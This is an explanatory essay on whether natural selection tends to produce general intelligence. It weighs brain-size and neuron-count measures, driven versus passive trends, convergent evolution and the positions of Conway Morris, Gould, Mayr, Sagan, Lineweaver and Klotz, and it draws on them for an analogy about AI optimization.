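# Does natural selection reliably favor general intelligence, and what would that imply for AI?

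## What the question means and how it can be measured

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. Humans have far more of it than any other known animal, and the human brain evolved by natural selection. Some biologists and philosophers think selection tends to make animals more intelligent, given enough time. Others regard the human mind as an oddity, since a vast number of lineages have done well with small brains or none.

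The disagreement matters for AI because of an argument by analogy. Evolution is an optimization process in which variants that leave more offspring become more common, and over a few billion years this blind process produced creatures that reason and plan. Training a neural network is also an optimization process, and so, more loosely, is competition between companies. The argument is that because strong optimization produced minds once, it will probably produce them elsewhere too. The argument's strength depends on whether minds were a typical product of evolution or a fluke.

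"Evolution favors intelligence" can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that evolution *can* produce general intelligence, and the single example of humans is enough to prove it. A stronger claim is that evolution *often raises* cognitive ability. Because this is a claim about frequency, testing it requires counting how many lineages gained ability, how many lost it, and how many stayed the same. A list of clever animals is not enough. The strongest claim is that evolution *reliably arrives* at human-like generality. Supporting it would require several independent lineages that got there, or good grounds for thinking that the others are evolving toward it. It would also require allowing for the fact that anyone asking the question must live on a planet where such intelligence evolved at least once.

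A raven that solves puzzles is decent evidence that selection often raises cognitive ability. It is much weaker evidence that selection reliably produces general intelligence, because lineages might improve only partway and then stop. The analogy with AI depends mostly on this second claim, but most of the biological data are about how often ability rises.

### Generality, g and agency

Psychologists measure a quantity called g that is easy to confuse with general intelligence. When many people take a range of cognitive tests, their scores correlate positively, so those who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on mental rotation. The statistical factor behind these correlations is g. It describes how individuals differ from one another, not how broad their abilities are. A species could have a g factor even if its members could only remember where they hid food and recognize their rivals,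 and could learn nothing new. Scores on the two tasks would correlate if healthier brains did both better. A population of identical, very versatile clones would have no g, because there would be no differences to correlate. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, list reports of such a factor in animals from primates to pigeons, though researchers dispute how to interpret it.

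Agency, or goal-directedness, is distinct from generality. An agent chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. A chess program has considerable agency in one narrow domain. A system that answered questions about law, chemistry and cooking, but did nothing between questions, would have breadth but hardly any agency. In animals the two occur together, because selection can favor knowledge only through its effects on what the animal does. A mouse with broad knowledge but no goals would starve. The biological record is therefore a poor guide to whether generality and agency would also occur together in a system that does not have to feed itself.

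### Brain size and its corrections

Biologists who study the history of intelligence mostly study brains. They can't observe the behavior of extinct animals, so they estimate brain size from endocasts, which are casts of the inside of a fossil skull's braincase. They then use brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability, although it is an unreliable one.

Absolute size runs into trouble as soon as the comparison leaves close relatives. A sperm whale's brain weighs almost 8 kg, according to Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, which is about six times the human figure. Even within our own species size explains little. Cairó (2017), in *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, cites a meta-analysis of 88 studies that put the correlation between brain volume and intelligence at about 0.24. Square that and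 volume accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in scores. (Most other studies land between 0.3 and 0.4, which is still only 9 to 16 percent.)

The ratio of brain mass to body mass is also a poor measure of intelligence, because small animals have proportionally large brains. According to BrainFacts' *Does Brain Size Matter?*, the brain makes up about 2.7 percent of body mass in marmosets, small monkeys not known for high intelligence, compared with 2.0 percent in humans.

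The usual fix is relative brain size, which compares brain mass with what body mass predicts. The prediction comes from a power law, brain = k × body^a. When the logarithm of brain mass is plotted against the logarithm of body mass, mammals fall near a straight line with slope a. Schoenemann (2013), in *Hominid Brain Evolution*, gives a correlation of 0.95 for that line, but notes that the plausible range of brain sizes at any one body size spans at least a factor of ten. The correlation can be high despite this spread because mammals range from shrews to whales, and brain size varies far more across that whole range than it does at any one body size.

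Harry Jerison, who spent his career on the evolution of brain size, boiled this down to a single number, the encephalization quotient (EQ). It is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for an animal of that body mass. With both masses in grams:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An average mammal has an EQ of 1. For a 65 kg human, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 0.12 × 1,617 = 194 g. A 1,350 g brain therefore gives an EQ of 1,350 / 194, or about 7. For a 45 kg chimpanzee, the expected brain mass is 152 g, so a 400 g brain gives an EQ of about 2.6. Individual specimens vary around these values. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025) lists EQs of 6.72 and 5.81 for two human specimens and 2.28 for a chimpanzee with a 371 g brain and a 50 kg body.

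Jerison justified the exponent of 2/3 by arguing that a brain builds a model of the outside world from sensory input, that much of this input arrives through the body surface, and that surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume. Schoenemann objects that the cross-section of the spinal cord, a fair proxy for the number of fibers linking body and brain, grows more slowly than surface area. The exponent measured across mammals is also closer to 0.76. The total energy available to an animal rises with body size at about the same rate, so brain size may simply depend on how much energy the body can supply.

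None of this would matter much if the exponent made no difference to the answer. It does make a difference. Here are the same human and the same chimpanzee against Jerison's curve and against two others that Schoenemann gives, counting a cubic centimeter of brain as a gram:

| Curve for the expected brain | Expected for the human | Human score | Chimpanzee score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerison, 0.12 × mass^(2/3) | 194 g | 7.0 | 2.6 |
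| Average mammal, 0.059 × mass^0.76 | 268 g | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Average primate, 0.087 × mass^0.77 | 442 g | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Narrower groups have their own curves. *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* uses an exponent of 0.57, fitted to squirrels and their relatives. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that this invalidates EQ, because without a universal exponent no mammal has an "expected" brain size. Willemet also objects that brains of different groups are not scaled copies of one design. For the same size of medulla (the lowest part of the brainstem), monkeys and apes have on average about twice as much neocortex as carnivores, so a gram of monkey brain differs in composition from a gram of cat brain.

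EQ also depends on body size, so it can change when the brain does not. A person who goes from 65 kg to 85 kg drops from an EQ of 7.0 to 5.8 with the same brain. Nobody would use EQ to track an individual this way, but a species' body size can also change over evolutionary time without a matching change in its brain. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that carnivore brain size lagged behind changes in body size. If so, a shift in EQ may reflect only a change in the body.

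In a Grand Valley State University news item about a comparison of primate species, the psychologist Robert Deaner called controlling completely for body size "almost certainly a mistake", but thought some correction necessary. Men, for instance, have larger brains than women on average, with no consistent difference in IQ. *A farewell to EQ* takes primate species whose males are much bigger than the females, assumes that the sexes are cognitively equal, and draws a line between the male and female averages. The slope is about 0.27, far below 2/3. Scores based on that line fit the results of cognitive studies better than EQ does, and the paper recommends dropping EQ for primates and presumably for other mammals and birds.

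A change of slope that large can reverse a ranking. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues examined a minke whale with a brain of 2,684 g, and the species averages 6.76 tons. Jerison's formula gives an EQ of 0.63, about a quarter of the chimpanzee's and below the 1.02 that Jerison and colleagues list for a domestic cat. With a slope of 0.27 and the human score set at 100, the whale scores 57 and the chimpanzee 33. Applying a slope from primates to whales is a stretch, and the 57 should not be taken as a finding about whales, but it gives an idea of how much any cross-species ranking depends on the choice of exponent.

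### Counting neurons and testing behavior

Since brain size is an unreliable measure, counting neurons may be better. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the human total as 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the African elephant's much bigger brain at only 5.6 billion cortical neurons, below the chimpanzee's estimated 8 billion. Ranking these species by cortical neurons matches most people's intuitions about their intelligence, which is a large part of the measure's appeal.

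Whales may be less of an exception than earlier neuron counts suggested. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reported that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neocortical neurons as a human, and an earlier count gave the minke whale 12.8 billion. Both used stereology, in which a researcher counts cells in sampled slices of tissue and scales up. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cut half a minke whale's brain into blocks, ground each block in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remained in the liquid, stained the nuclei and counted samples. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, a quarter of the earlier figure. They also found 54.2 billion in the cerebellum, 94 percent of the brain's total, so a whole-brain count would mostly reflect the cerebellum rather than the cortex.

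Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues had earlier cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no superior cognitive abilities, and they withdrew that argument when the new count appeared (*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, 2025). They accept that neuron counts are linked to cognition, but call them noisy predictors and only one factor among many. By their calculation, body mass explains 78 to 82 percent of the variation in neuron counts of the telencephalon (the forebrain, including the cortex) across mammals, and around 90 percent across primates. Humans have about as many of these neurons as expected for a primate of their weight. Neuron counts therefore also have the body-size problem, and neurons cannot be counted in fossils.

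Behavioral tests come closest to measuring intelligence itself. *The lemur baseline* used a standard set of tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to compare lemurs with monkeys and apes. But an animal can fail a test for many reasons. Willemet stresses that differences in behavior between species have emotional as well as cognitive sources, and a timid or bored animal can score as low as an unintelligent one. The tests also cover only living species, usually a few at a time, and their results do not always match brain measures. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that EQ and cognitive ability rank capuchin monkeys and gorillas in opposite orders.

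For long stretches of time, though, relative brain size from endocasts is the only measure available. Fossil EQs are even more uncertain because the body mass is also an estimate. Jerison died while the 2025 paper was in review, and his coauthors report that they could not trace the source of every body mass in the table.

### Driven and passive trends

Even a perfect record of rising average cognitive ability would not show that evolution pushes animals toward intelligence. An average can rise in two ways, which the paleobiologist Daniel McShea separated in 1994 and Gregory (2008) reviews in *Evolutionary Trends*. In a driven trend, the average rises because most lineages are under pressure in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages that start near a lower limit vary in all directions, and the average rises because they cannot go below that limit.

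A small random walk makes the passive case concrete. Start sixteen lineages at 0, which is also the floor. At each step a lineage moves up one unit or down one unit with equal chance, and if a move would take it below the floor it stays put. On average this happens:

| Step | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
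| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

After four steps, the mean has risen to 1.19 and the maximum to 4, and both rose at every step. Yet 0 is still the most common value, and the rules don't favor increases. An observer at 4 who traced its ancestry would see four increases in a row.

If each lineage instead has a three in four chance of moving up at each step, then after four steps the mean is 2.4, the most common value is 2, and only 11 percent of lineages are still at the floor, compared with 37.5 percent when the odds were even. The gap widens with time, because with even odds the mean grows only roughly as the square root of the number of steps. After 400 steps, the mean is about 15 with even odds and about 200 with the upward bias.

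One of McShea's tests for a driven trend is to track the group's minimum. If the lowest value rises along with the average, the trend is probably driven, because a passive trend leaves some lineages at the bottom. The test can miss a driven trend, as in the loaded walk above, where some lineages are still at 0 after four steps. It can also wrongly indicate one, because the minimum in real groups can rise when the low-scoring branches happen to go extinct.

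Another test is to look at subgroups far from the limit. If sixteen lineages start at 10 instead of 0 and move by fair dice, after four steps they form a symmetrical hump centered on 10, because the limit is too far away to affect them. If such a subgroup is lopsided in the same direction as the whole group, something is probably pushing on it too.

The most powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many lineages rose and how many fell. The result depends on which ancestors are included. Between the third and fourth steps of the fair walk, eight lineages rise, five fall and three stay put, which looks like a bias toward increase. Leaving out the six that started at the floor and so could not fall gives five rises and five falls. True ancestor-descendant pairs are very rare in the fossil record, so researchers compare earlier and later species of the same genus,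 or use an evolutionary tree to pair them up. Gregory warns that reconstructing ancestors from living species alone is especially inaccurate when there has been a trend, which is what the test is meant to detect.

An evolutionary trend can look driven when it is not, as happened with horses. In the fuller fossil record that Gregory describes, horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kg from 55 million to 20 million years ago. They then diversified, with some lineages growing, some hardly changing and some shrinking. For a century, textbooks instead showed a steady progression from a small forest animal to the modern horse. They would not have shown this progression if the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the one to survive.

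McShea applied the same reasoning to primate intelligence. If its rise was driven, we may expect it to continue. If the rise was passive, then most primates, especially those far out on the tail of the distribution like humans, are "just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it". Applying these tests to real brains requires fossil data.

Whether a trend is driven or passive does not settle whether natural selection caused it. Selection can cause a passive trend, for instance by killing off anything below a certain level of complexity while leaving everything above it free to vary. Something other than selection can also cause a driven trend. For example, an arthropod's many legs start out nearly alike, so almost any change to them, useful or not, makes them more different from one another and the animal more complex. A passive trend in brain size would therefore be compatible with every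 enlargement having been an adaptation to a particular way of life. But it would rule out a general pressure toward bigger brains across most lineages, which would be the most natural support for the claim that evolution reliably arrives at human-like minds.

### Convergent and parallel evolution

The other main source of evidence is convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve independently in separate lineages. If the same trait evolves repeatedly in distantly related animals, it was probably not a fluke. Ghazanfar's working rule is that a trait shared by two close relatives was presumably present in their common ancestor, while a trait shared by two distant relatives is convergent if their common ancestor probably lacked it.

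In parallel evolution, a trait also evolves more than once, but the lineages start with the same inherited features. Schoenemann reports that relative brain size seems to have grown separately in the monkeys of the Americas and in the group that includes Old World monkeys, apes and humans. Both lineages started with a primate's brain, hands and eyes, so the two increases are evidence about how primates tend to evolve, but only weak evidence about animals in general. Dolphins are a more independent case because their closest living relatives on land are fairly small-brained hoofed mammals, though dolphins also started with a mammal's cortex.

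The difference between convergent and parallel evolution is a matter of degree. All vertebrates inherited neurons and a basic brain layout from a common ancestor, so a crow and an ape can be convergent in their problem solving but parallel in the cells that produce it. Whether they count as two independent trials of evolution or fewer depends on how much that inheritance contributed to their problem solving.

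## The two main readings of the evolutionary record

Some people think selection tends toward intelligence. Others see intelligence as one adaptation among many, useful to a few animals in particular circumstances. The two groups draw these opposite conclusions from much the same fossils and living animals.

### The case for a tendency toward intelligence

In 1868 the French paleontologist Lartet, in *Progression organique des mammifères*, reported that the earlier a fossil mammal lived, the smaller its brain was relative to its head and body. Earlier brains also had fewer folds and proportionally larger olfactory lobes, which handle smell. Lartet compared casts from two genets, small catlike carnivores, one living and one from the early Miocene, roughly 20 million years ago. The fossil skull was a third longer and a quarter wider, but its brain was no bigger. He attributed the increase in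 relative brain size to a tendency of living nature toward perfection, with no definite limit. But he offered this only as a hypothesis about certain groups of mammals, and when a colleague asked about reptiles and birds, he answered that he had spoken only of mammals.

Six years later, Marsh's *Small Size of the Brain in Tertiary Mammals* gave a more dramatic example. Marsh, a paleontologist at Yale, had collected giant extinct mammals from the Rocky Mountain region. *Dinoceras*, from the Eocene, was nearly as bulky as an elephant, but its brain cavity was at most an eighth the size of a living rhinoceros's. *Brontotherium*, from rocks that Marsh dated to the Miocene, was about as big as *Dinoceras* and had a brain the size of an Indian rhinoceros's. A mastodon from the Pliocene had only a slightly larger body but a much larger brain, though still smaller than a living elephant's. Marsh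 saw the same progression in horses and every other group he had examined.

However, Marsh's giants do not form a line of descent. *Dinoceras* left no living descendants, *Brontotherium* was a relative of horses and rhinoceroses, and mastodons belong with the elephants. Comparing the largest animal available from each of three epochs cannot show whether lineages grew brainier or brainier lineages replaced the others. The horses are closer to a true line of descent, but textbooks later presented their evolution as a steady progression, which the fuller record does not show. Bertrand and colleagues point out that even Jerison's version of the pattern, a century later, relied on a small sample of skulls of uncertain age.

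Lartet and Marsh described a pattern but did little to explain it. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins explains it by arms races. Faster cheetahs catch the slower gazelles, the surviving gazelles breed faster offspring, and then only the fastest cheetahs eat well. Because each rival adapts to the other, selection can push in the same direction for a very long time, whereas adaptation to a cold climate stops once the coat is thick enough. Dawkins writes in *There Is Grandeur in This View of Life* that without these escalating races, there would be no nervous systems able to see anything, let alone understand it.

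The biologist who writes the blog Darwin's Jackal explains, following Dawkins and his colleague John Krebs, that this progress leaves the fastest antelope no fitter than its ancestors were, because its contemporaries and predators are faster too. In *Human chauvinism* (1997), Dawkins defined progress without reference to humans. A lineage progresses when it accumulates features that improve its fit to its own way of life. By that definition, a bat's sonar counts as much as a primate's cortex. So Dawkins's argument gives reason to expect cumulative improvement in each lineage's fit to its way of life, but better brains only where outwitting a rival works better than outrunning or poisoning it.

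Astronomers have often gone further. In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) describes asking Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilizations, for his best evidence that evolution converges on human-like intelligence. Drake replied that brains had grown steadily in all kinds of animals. He said mass extinctions had not interrupted this growth and might have sped it up, since animals with better brains cope better with sudden change. He thought a living world could evolve many intelligent species, given enough time.

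The British paleontologist Simon Conway Morris made the most developed biological case, in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected examples of convergence, such as the sabertoothed hunters that evolved separately among placental mammals and among relatives of the marsupials. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight, and eyes arose many times. Conway Morris infers that few designs work well and that evolution repeatedly produces the same ones because it tests enormous numbers of variants. In his view, it is no accident that some lineage reaches a given solution, though chance may determine which one. He applies this argument to minds, and *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) summarizes his conclusion as being that human-like intelligence is predictable and probable.

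In a later talk in Tokyo, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*, Conway Morris argued that other animals are rather dim. Crows and chimpanzees use tools up to a point, but he thinks they will never match humans in introspection or abstraction, or grasp irony or complex numbers. The magazine's writer thought this seemed to contradict parts of the book.

The two positions can both be true, but together they weaken the argument from convergence, because the clever animals in the catalog would show only that lineages often get partway. Conway Morris could answer that every lineage is partway before it crosses the gap. But that would help him only if the clever animals were on their way across, which he doesn't believe.

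### The case for a local adaptation

The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson stated the opposing view in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" (1964). He argued that any species results from a very long chain of events, each of which could have gone differently. "If the causal chain had been different, *Homo sapiens* would not exist," he wrote (quoted on David Darling's website). Extinct species never evolve a second time on Earth, so nobody should expect to find *Homo sapiens* on another planet. According to the NASA volume *Life In The Universe*, Simpson had earlier concluded that the only universal trend in evolution is the tendency of life to expand.

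Simpson's argument proves that evolution will not produce *Homo sapiens* twice, which few people on the other side would deny, but it leaves open whether something else with comparable abilities would evolve. Stephen Jay Gould, a paleontologist at Harvard, addressed that broader question with a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the Cambrian, some 500 million years ago, and letting it play again. Gould thought no observer at the time could have predicted which animals would leave descendants, and that the chance of anything like human intelligence appearing in the replay was vanishingly small. Nobody can run the experiment, so how convincing it is depends on how sensitive one thinks evolution is to small early differences. Conway Morris, who had himself studied Cambrian fossils, came to the opposite view.

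Gould's *Full House* (1996) has a more statistical argument. It begins by asking why nobody in baseball bats .400 any more, meaning a hit in 40 percent of at-bats. Gould's answer is that players have improved overall and the differences among them have shrunk. Suppose, for illustration, that batting averages form a bell curve around .260. If the standard deviation is .040, about one player in 4,300 reaches .400. If it falls to .030, only about one in 650,000 does. The best averages disappear although nobody has become a worse hitter. An extreme can therefore change because the spread changed, even if the average stayed the same.

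In Gould's account, the range of life's complexity widened through a passive trend that started at a lower limit, the simplicity of bacteria, where most life has remained.

Robert Wright, in Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), points out that Gould would not grant in *Wonderful Life* that complexity had tended to grow, but by *Full House* allowed that the complexity of the most complex species might. (Wright discloses that he had reviewed Gould harshly and that Gould had responded in kind.) If that maximum tends to rise, very complex animals become more likely over time even though nothing pushes the average lineage toward complexity. A passive trend is therefore compatible with intelligence evolving eventually, but it doesn't explain why the most complex species should become more intelligent in particular, since animals can be complex in many other ways.

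Dawkins and Gould disagreed loudly, but Sterelny observes in *Dawkins vs. Gould* that both thought complex adaptations normally arise through a long series of small changes. They differed over what such series add up to, and even the arms race can be used to support either view. *What Can Life on Earth Tell Us About Life in the Universe?* (Lineweaver and Chopra, 2012) compares it to the screech of a microphone held too near a loudspeaker, where feedback amplifies some arbitrary noise until it drowns out everything else. Early life adapted to temperature and acidity, which did not change in response. Lineweaver and Chopra argue that once organisms adapted mainly to one another, evolution became divergent and dependent on its own past. Dawkins concludes from this feedback that evolution has a direction, while they conclude that it is unpredictable. Both can be right if each arms race has its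 own direction. Many lineages would then show sustained trends, in horns or venom or speed, with no common trend toward brains.

The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated the search for alien civilizations in a newsletter in 1995, reprinted as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996). Mayr went through the tree of life and counted the lineages that never produced intelligence. Bacteria and their relatives were the only life on Earth for 2 billion years without producing it. Fungi and plants produced millions of species, none of them intelligent. Only one major group of animals eventually led to intelligence, and within that group, only one of about 24 orders of mammals did. Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed, and only one founded a civilization. Eyes, by contrast, evolved scores of times, as one would expect of a trait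 that selection favors.

Sagan argued that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. He also broadened the target from humans to their functional equivalent, meaning any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry. Each route to such a creature might be very unlikely, but there may be many routes, and their chances add up. He answered Mayr's point about microbes by saying that microbes *did* evolve smartness, since they are our ancestors. Lineweaver rightly objects that Mayr meant the microbial lineages that split from ours and went on evolving separately, for about 3 billion years in the case of bacteria.

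Sagan had a better reply to the figure of one in 50 billion. If life on Earth is a guide to life elsewhere, as Mayr assumed, then other planets with life would also have billions of species, one of which would become intelligent. If each of 50 billion species on a planet has a one in 50 billion chance of becoming intelligent, the expected number of intelligent species is one, and the probability of at least one is about 63 percent. So even if very few species become intelligent, a large fraction of planets with life could have an intelligent species. Sagan said that if one planet is too small a sample to support this conclusion, it is also too small to support Mayr's.

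Mayr's count shows that there is no general selection pressure toward high intelligence in life on Earth. He offered two explanations for its rarity: either selection does not favor high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy. If selection does not favor it, most animals should show no movement toward intelligence, even where they could sustain it. If it is hard to acquire, many lineages should become somewhat more intelligent and then stall. Mayr noted that ravens, parrots, porpoises and monkeys have what he called rudiments of intelligence, which seems to fit the second explanation better.

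The psychologist Steven Pinker questioned why anyone finds human uniqueness remarkable. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), he compared language to the elephant's trunk, which no other living animal has. He imagined elephants who were biologists and puzzled over why only they had trunks. Nobody else finds the trunk mysterious or thinks evolution was heading for it.

### Lineweaver's test

Charles Lineweaver, an Australian astrobiologist, has done the most to turn this skepticism into a test. He calls the view he opposes the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which apes take up speech, farming and rifles after humans lose their place. Continents that spent a long time apart serve as natural experiments, because if there were an "intelligence niche" that lineages tend to fill, lineages on each continent should have filled it independently.

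His main example is Australia, which has been isolated for 55 to 100 million years, according to OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022). Kangaroos, egg-laying mammals and a flightless bird weighing half a ton evolved there in that time, but no primates and nothing resembling a human. Humans evolved only in Africa. South America, an island for most of the last 60 million years, is arguably a better test, because monkeys arrived there from Africa more than 30 million years ago. Their relative brain size increased, apparently independently of the African line, but no human-like species evolved.

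How much do such failures prove? Count Australia, South America and Madagascar as three trials and suppose each had the same chance of producing human-like intelligence:

| Chance per landmass | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 51% |

Three failures make it very hard to believe that general intelligence was nearly certain to evolve on each landmass, but they are only weak evidence against a one-in-five chance. Africa should not count as a success in the table, because no one would be here to count unless intelligence had evolved somewhere. The trials are also unequal. OpenMind cites Darwin's point that a small territory supports fewer individuals and so yields fewer favorable variations, which makes Madagascar a poor trial and Australia a weaker one than Africa.

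Timing is a more serious difficulty. Humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and soon spread nearly everywhere. If Australia had been on course to produce an intelligent species just 1 percent behind Africa's schedule, it would have needed at least another half million years, and humans arrived before then. Sagan made a similar point about civilizations, that a slightly more capable competitor may eliminate others that could have succeeded later. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) likewise considers whether something kept Earth from having two species with human-like intelligence at once. Lineweaver allows that early animals with heads could have suppressed later ones, though he thinks this would be hard to establish. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* distinguishes how strongly selection pulls lineages into a niche from how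 many lineages the niche can hold. If a niche has room for only one, filling it would look like a fluke even if the pull were strong. But competition from humans can explain the absence of other intelligent species only over the last few hundred thousand years, and no Australian animal seems to have been close to human-like intelligence.

Lineweaver also criticizes the best-known chart of the supposed trend, Jerison's plot of relative brain size over the past 200 million years, which puts humans at the top. He argues that Jerison took the trait in which humans are extreme and traced it backward, so the line had to rise, because the trait was less extreme in our ancestors. Lineweaver draws the same kind of chart for noses, using a "nasalization quotient" of nose length to body length, and it climbs steadily toward the elephant. By the same method, one could trace the human sense of smell and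 conclude that evolution favors small olfactory lobes.

He then redraws Jerison's chart without three groups whose relative brain size rose after they branched off from the human line: the dolphins, the birds, and the hoofed mammals together with the carnivores. In the redrawn chart, relative brain size increases only along the line that leads to humans. The other groups, including insectivores, monkeys and apes, stay at about the same level after they branch off.

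The point about selection bias is correct and rules out the human lineage as evidence of a trend, but it doesn't show that there is no trend. If the chart included the three missing groups and left out the human line, it would have three rising groups and no falling ones, which if anything suggests an upward trend. Lineweaver replies that the lines don't represent species equally, since one stands for a single species and another for thousands, and that a plot of every species would show some going up, some going down and the vast majority staying put. He may be right, but he gives no count, and he describes his own nose chart as a crude illustration.

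Lineweaver also has an explanation for the three rising groups. Dolphins and humans last shared an ancestor about 85 million years ago, and that ancestor already had a head, a brain and some 500 million years' worth of genes for modifying both. Lineweaver compares these genes to a set of toggle switches. Thousands of species flipping the same switches will sometimes arrive at the same result, so the convergence may reflect a shared inheritance rather than a universal pressure. This inheritance explains how so many lineages could evolve bigger brains, but some local advantage still seems necessary to explain why several did. His argument establishes that the convergences are evidence about animals with vertebrate brains, not about life in general.

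Lineweaver's strictest criterion for convergence is too blunt for this question. He would pick branches at random from a tree of all life, with about 60 branches, and call a trait convergent only if two or more of the chosen branches had evolved it independently. Heads fail this test because they occur only on the animal branch. The Big Questions' *Are We Alone?* (2010) applies the criterion more widely and suggests that other traits fail too. The criterion excludes even powered flight, which evolved four times, because it evolved only in animals.

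His argument is stronger when he distinguishes a big brain from a human-like mind. Dolphins have had large brains relative to their body size for about 20 million years, but they have not built anything like a radio telescope. Living in water without hands may be enough to explain this, but that would still mean a large brain alone is not sufficient to produce such technology.

### Biomass and persistence

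Another way to judge the success of intelligence without favoring humans is to compare biomass. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites a 2018 census by Bar-On and colleagues that put the total mass of life on Earth at about 550 billion tons of carbon. Plants account for about 450 billion tons and bacteria for about 70 billion. Animals, the only organisms with neurons, account for about 2 billion, so more than 99 percent of living matter has no neurons.

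This is good evidence that brains are not necessary for success, but it is a poor comparison of strategies. Plants capture sunlight directly and animals live off what plants make, so animals would be a small fraction of the total however intelligent they were. Among mammals, by contrast, humans weigh about 0.06 billion tons, roughly eight times as much as all wild mammals combined.

Klotz, who works at a media university in Stuttgart, prefers to measure evolutionary success by persistence. He argues that a species that dies out can achieve nothing further, and that duration applies equally to organisms with and without brains. By his figures, cyanobacteria have existed for 2.7 to 3.5 billion years, sharks for over 400 million and horseshoe crabs for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The survivors of mass extinctions, he says, were typically small, able to eat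 many foods or able to shelter, and paleontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Meanwhile, humans have acquired several means of destroying themselves, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, mostly within a century. In what Klotz calls the existential risk paradox, general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. He concludes that its long-term survival value is unproven and possibly negative.

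The figure of 1,500 compares one species, *Homo sapiens*, with horseshoe crabs, a group of related genera in which no single species has lasted 450 million years. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with mammals, the group humans belong to, which goes back more than 200 million years. Compared with other single species, humans look ordinary or even durable. Mayr guessed that the average species lasts about 100,000 years, and humans have already lasted three times as long, although he added that the widespread species paleontologists usually find last for millions.

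Klotz also picks his long-lived lineages from among the survivors. Trilobites and ammonites had no general intelligence and went extinct, as did the great majority of species that ever lived. To show that intelligence shortens a lineage's life, one would need the rate at which unintelligent lineages die out and something to compare it with. Starting from the horseshoe crab repeats the mistake that Lineweaver found in Jerison's chart, except that the lineage is chosen for its longevity rather than its brain size.

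Even with a fair comparison, persistence would not settle whether selection favors intelligence. A trait spreads when its bearers leave more offspring than their neighbors, even if it makes the whole species more likely to die out later. Klotz recognizes this distinction and cites evidence that larger brains help individual birds survive while larger-brained mammals run a greater risk of extinction. He thinks the lineage's fate is what matters, which is defensible when judging the value of intelligence. But the lineage's fate is only indirectly relevant to how often evolution produces intelligence, because a trait that arises often and dies out quickly will look rare at any given moment.

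The human record is also short, at about 300,000 years. If extinction strikes at a constant rate, a species with an expected lifetime of 100,000 years has about a 5 percent chance of surviving that long, compared with 74 percent for an expected lifetime of 1 million years and 97 percent for 10 million. Human survival so far is therefore evidence against only the shortest of these lifetimes and cannot distinguish between the other two. It is even weaker evidence about dangers that did not exist before 1945. Klotz rightly admits that 300,000 years is far too short to draw conclusions, but this undercuts his suggestion, based on one species that has not died out, that self-endangerment is a predictable result of general intelligence.

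Klotz's evidence from mass extinctions has a similar limit. No animal with human-like intelligence was alive during any of the five great extinctions, so they can show at most whether modest differences in brain size affected survival. A study that did not measure brain size could not have detected even that effect. The evidence does count against Drake, whose argument depended on extinctions favoring more intelligent animals. Klotz grants that a species able to deflect an asteroid might fare differently, but he considers the case speculative.

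### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute concerns five points, the oldest of which is whether brain size increased in most lineages or only a few. Both sides accept that the largest brains have become larger over time. Lartet and Marsh compared too few animals to settle the question, and Lineweaver's "vast majority" and Drake's "all varieties of animals" both need to be checked by counting lineages.

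Mayr and Conway Morris also count the origins of intelligence differently. Mayr finds one because he counts civilizations, while Conway Morris finds many because he counts sophisticated behavior in animals. The total depends on what qualifies as intelligence and how much of it is attributed to inherited traits.

Older writers mostly overlooked the question of whether animal intelligence is general. A crow's cleverness is a step toward human intelligence if the crow has a smaller amount of the same ability. But if it instead has a few separate skills that selection improved one by one, even many examples of clever crows would not explain how general intelligence originated.

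Sagan's qualifier "other things being equal" sets aside the food a brain needs. Animals have to supply that food, so his maxim may hold for an ape but not for a mussel. The useful question is how often the benefits of intelligence outweigh the burden of feeding a brain.

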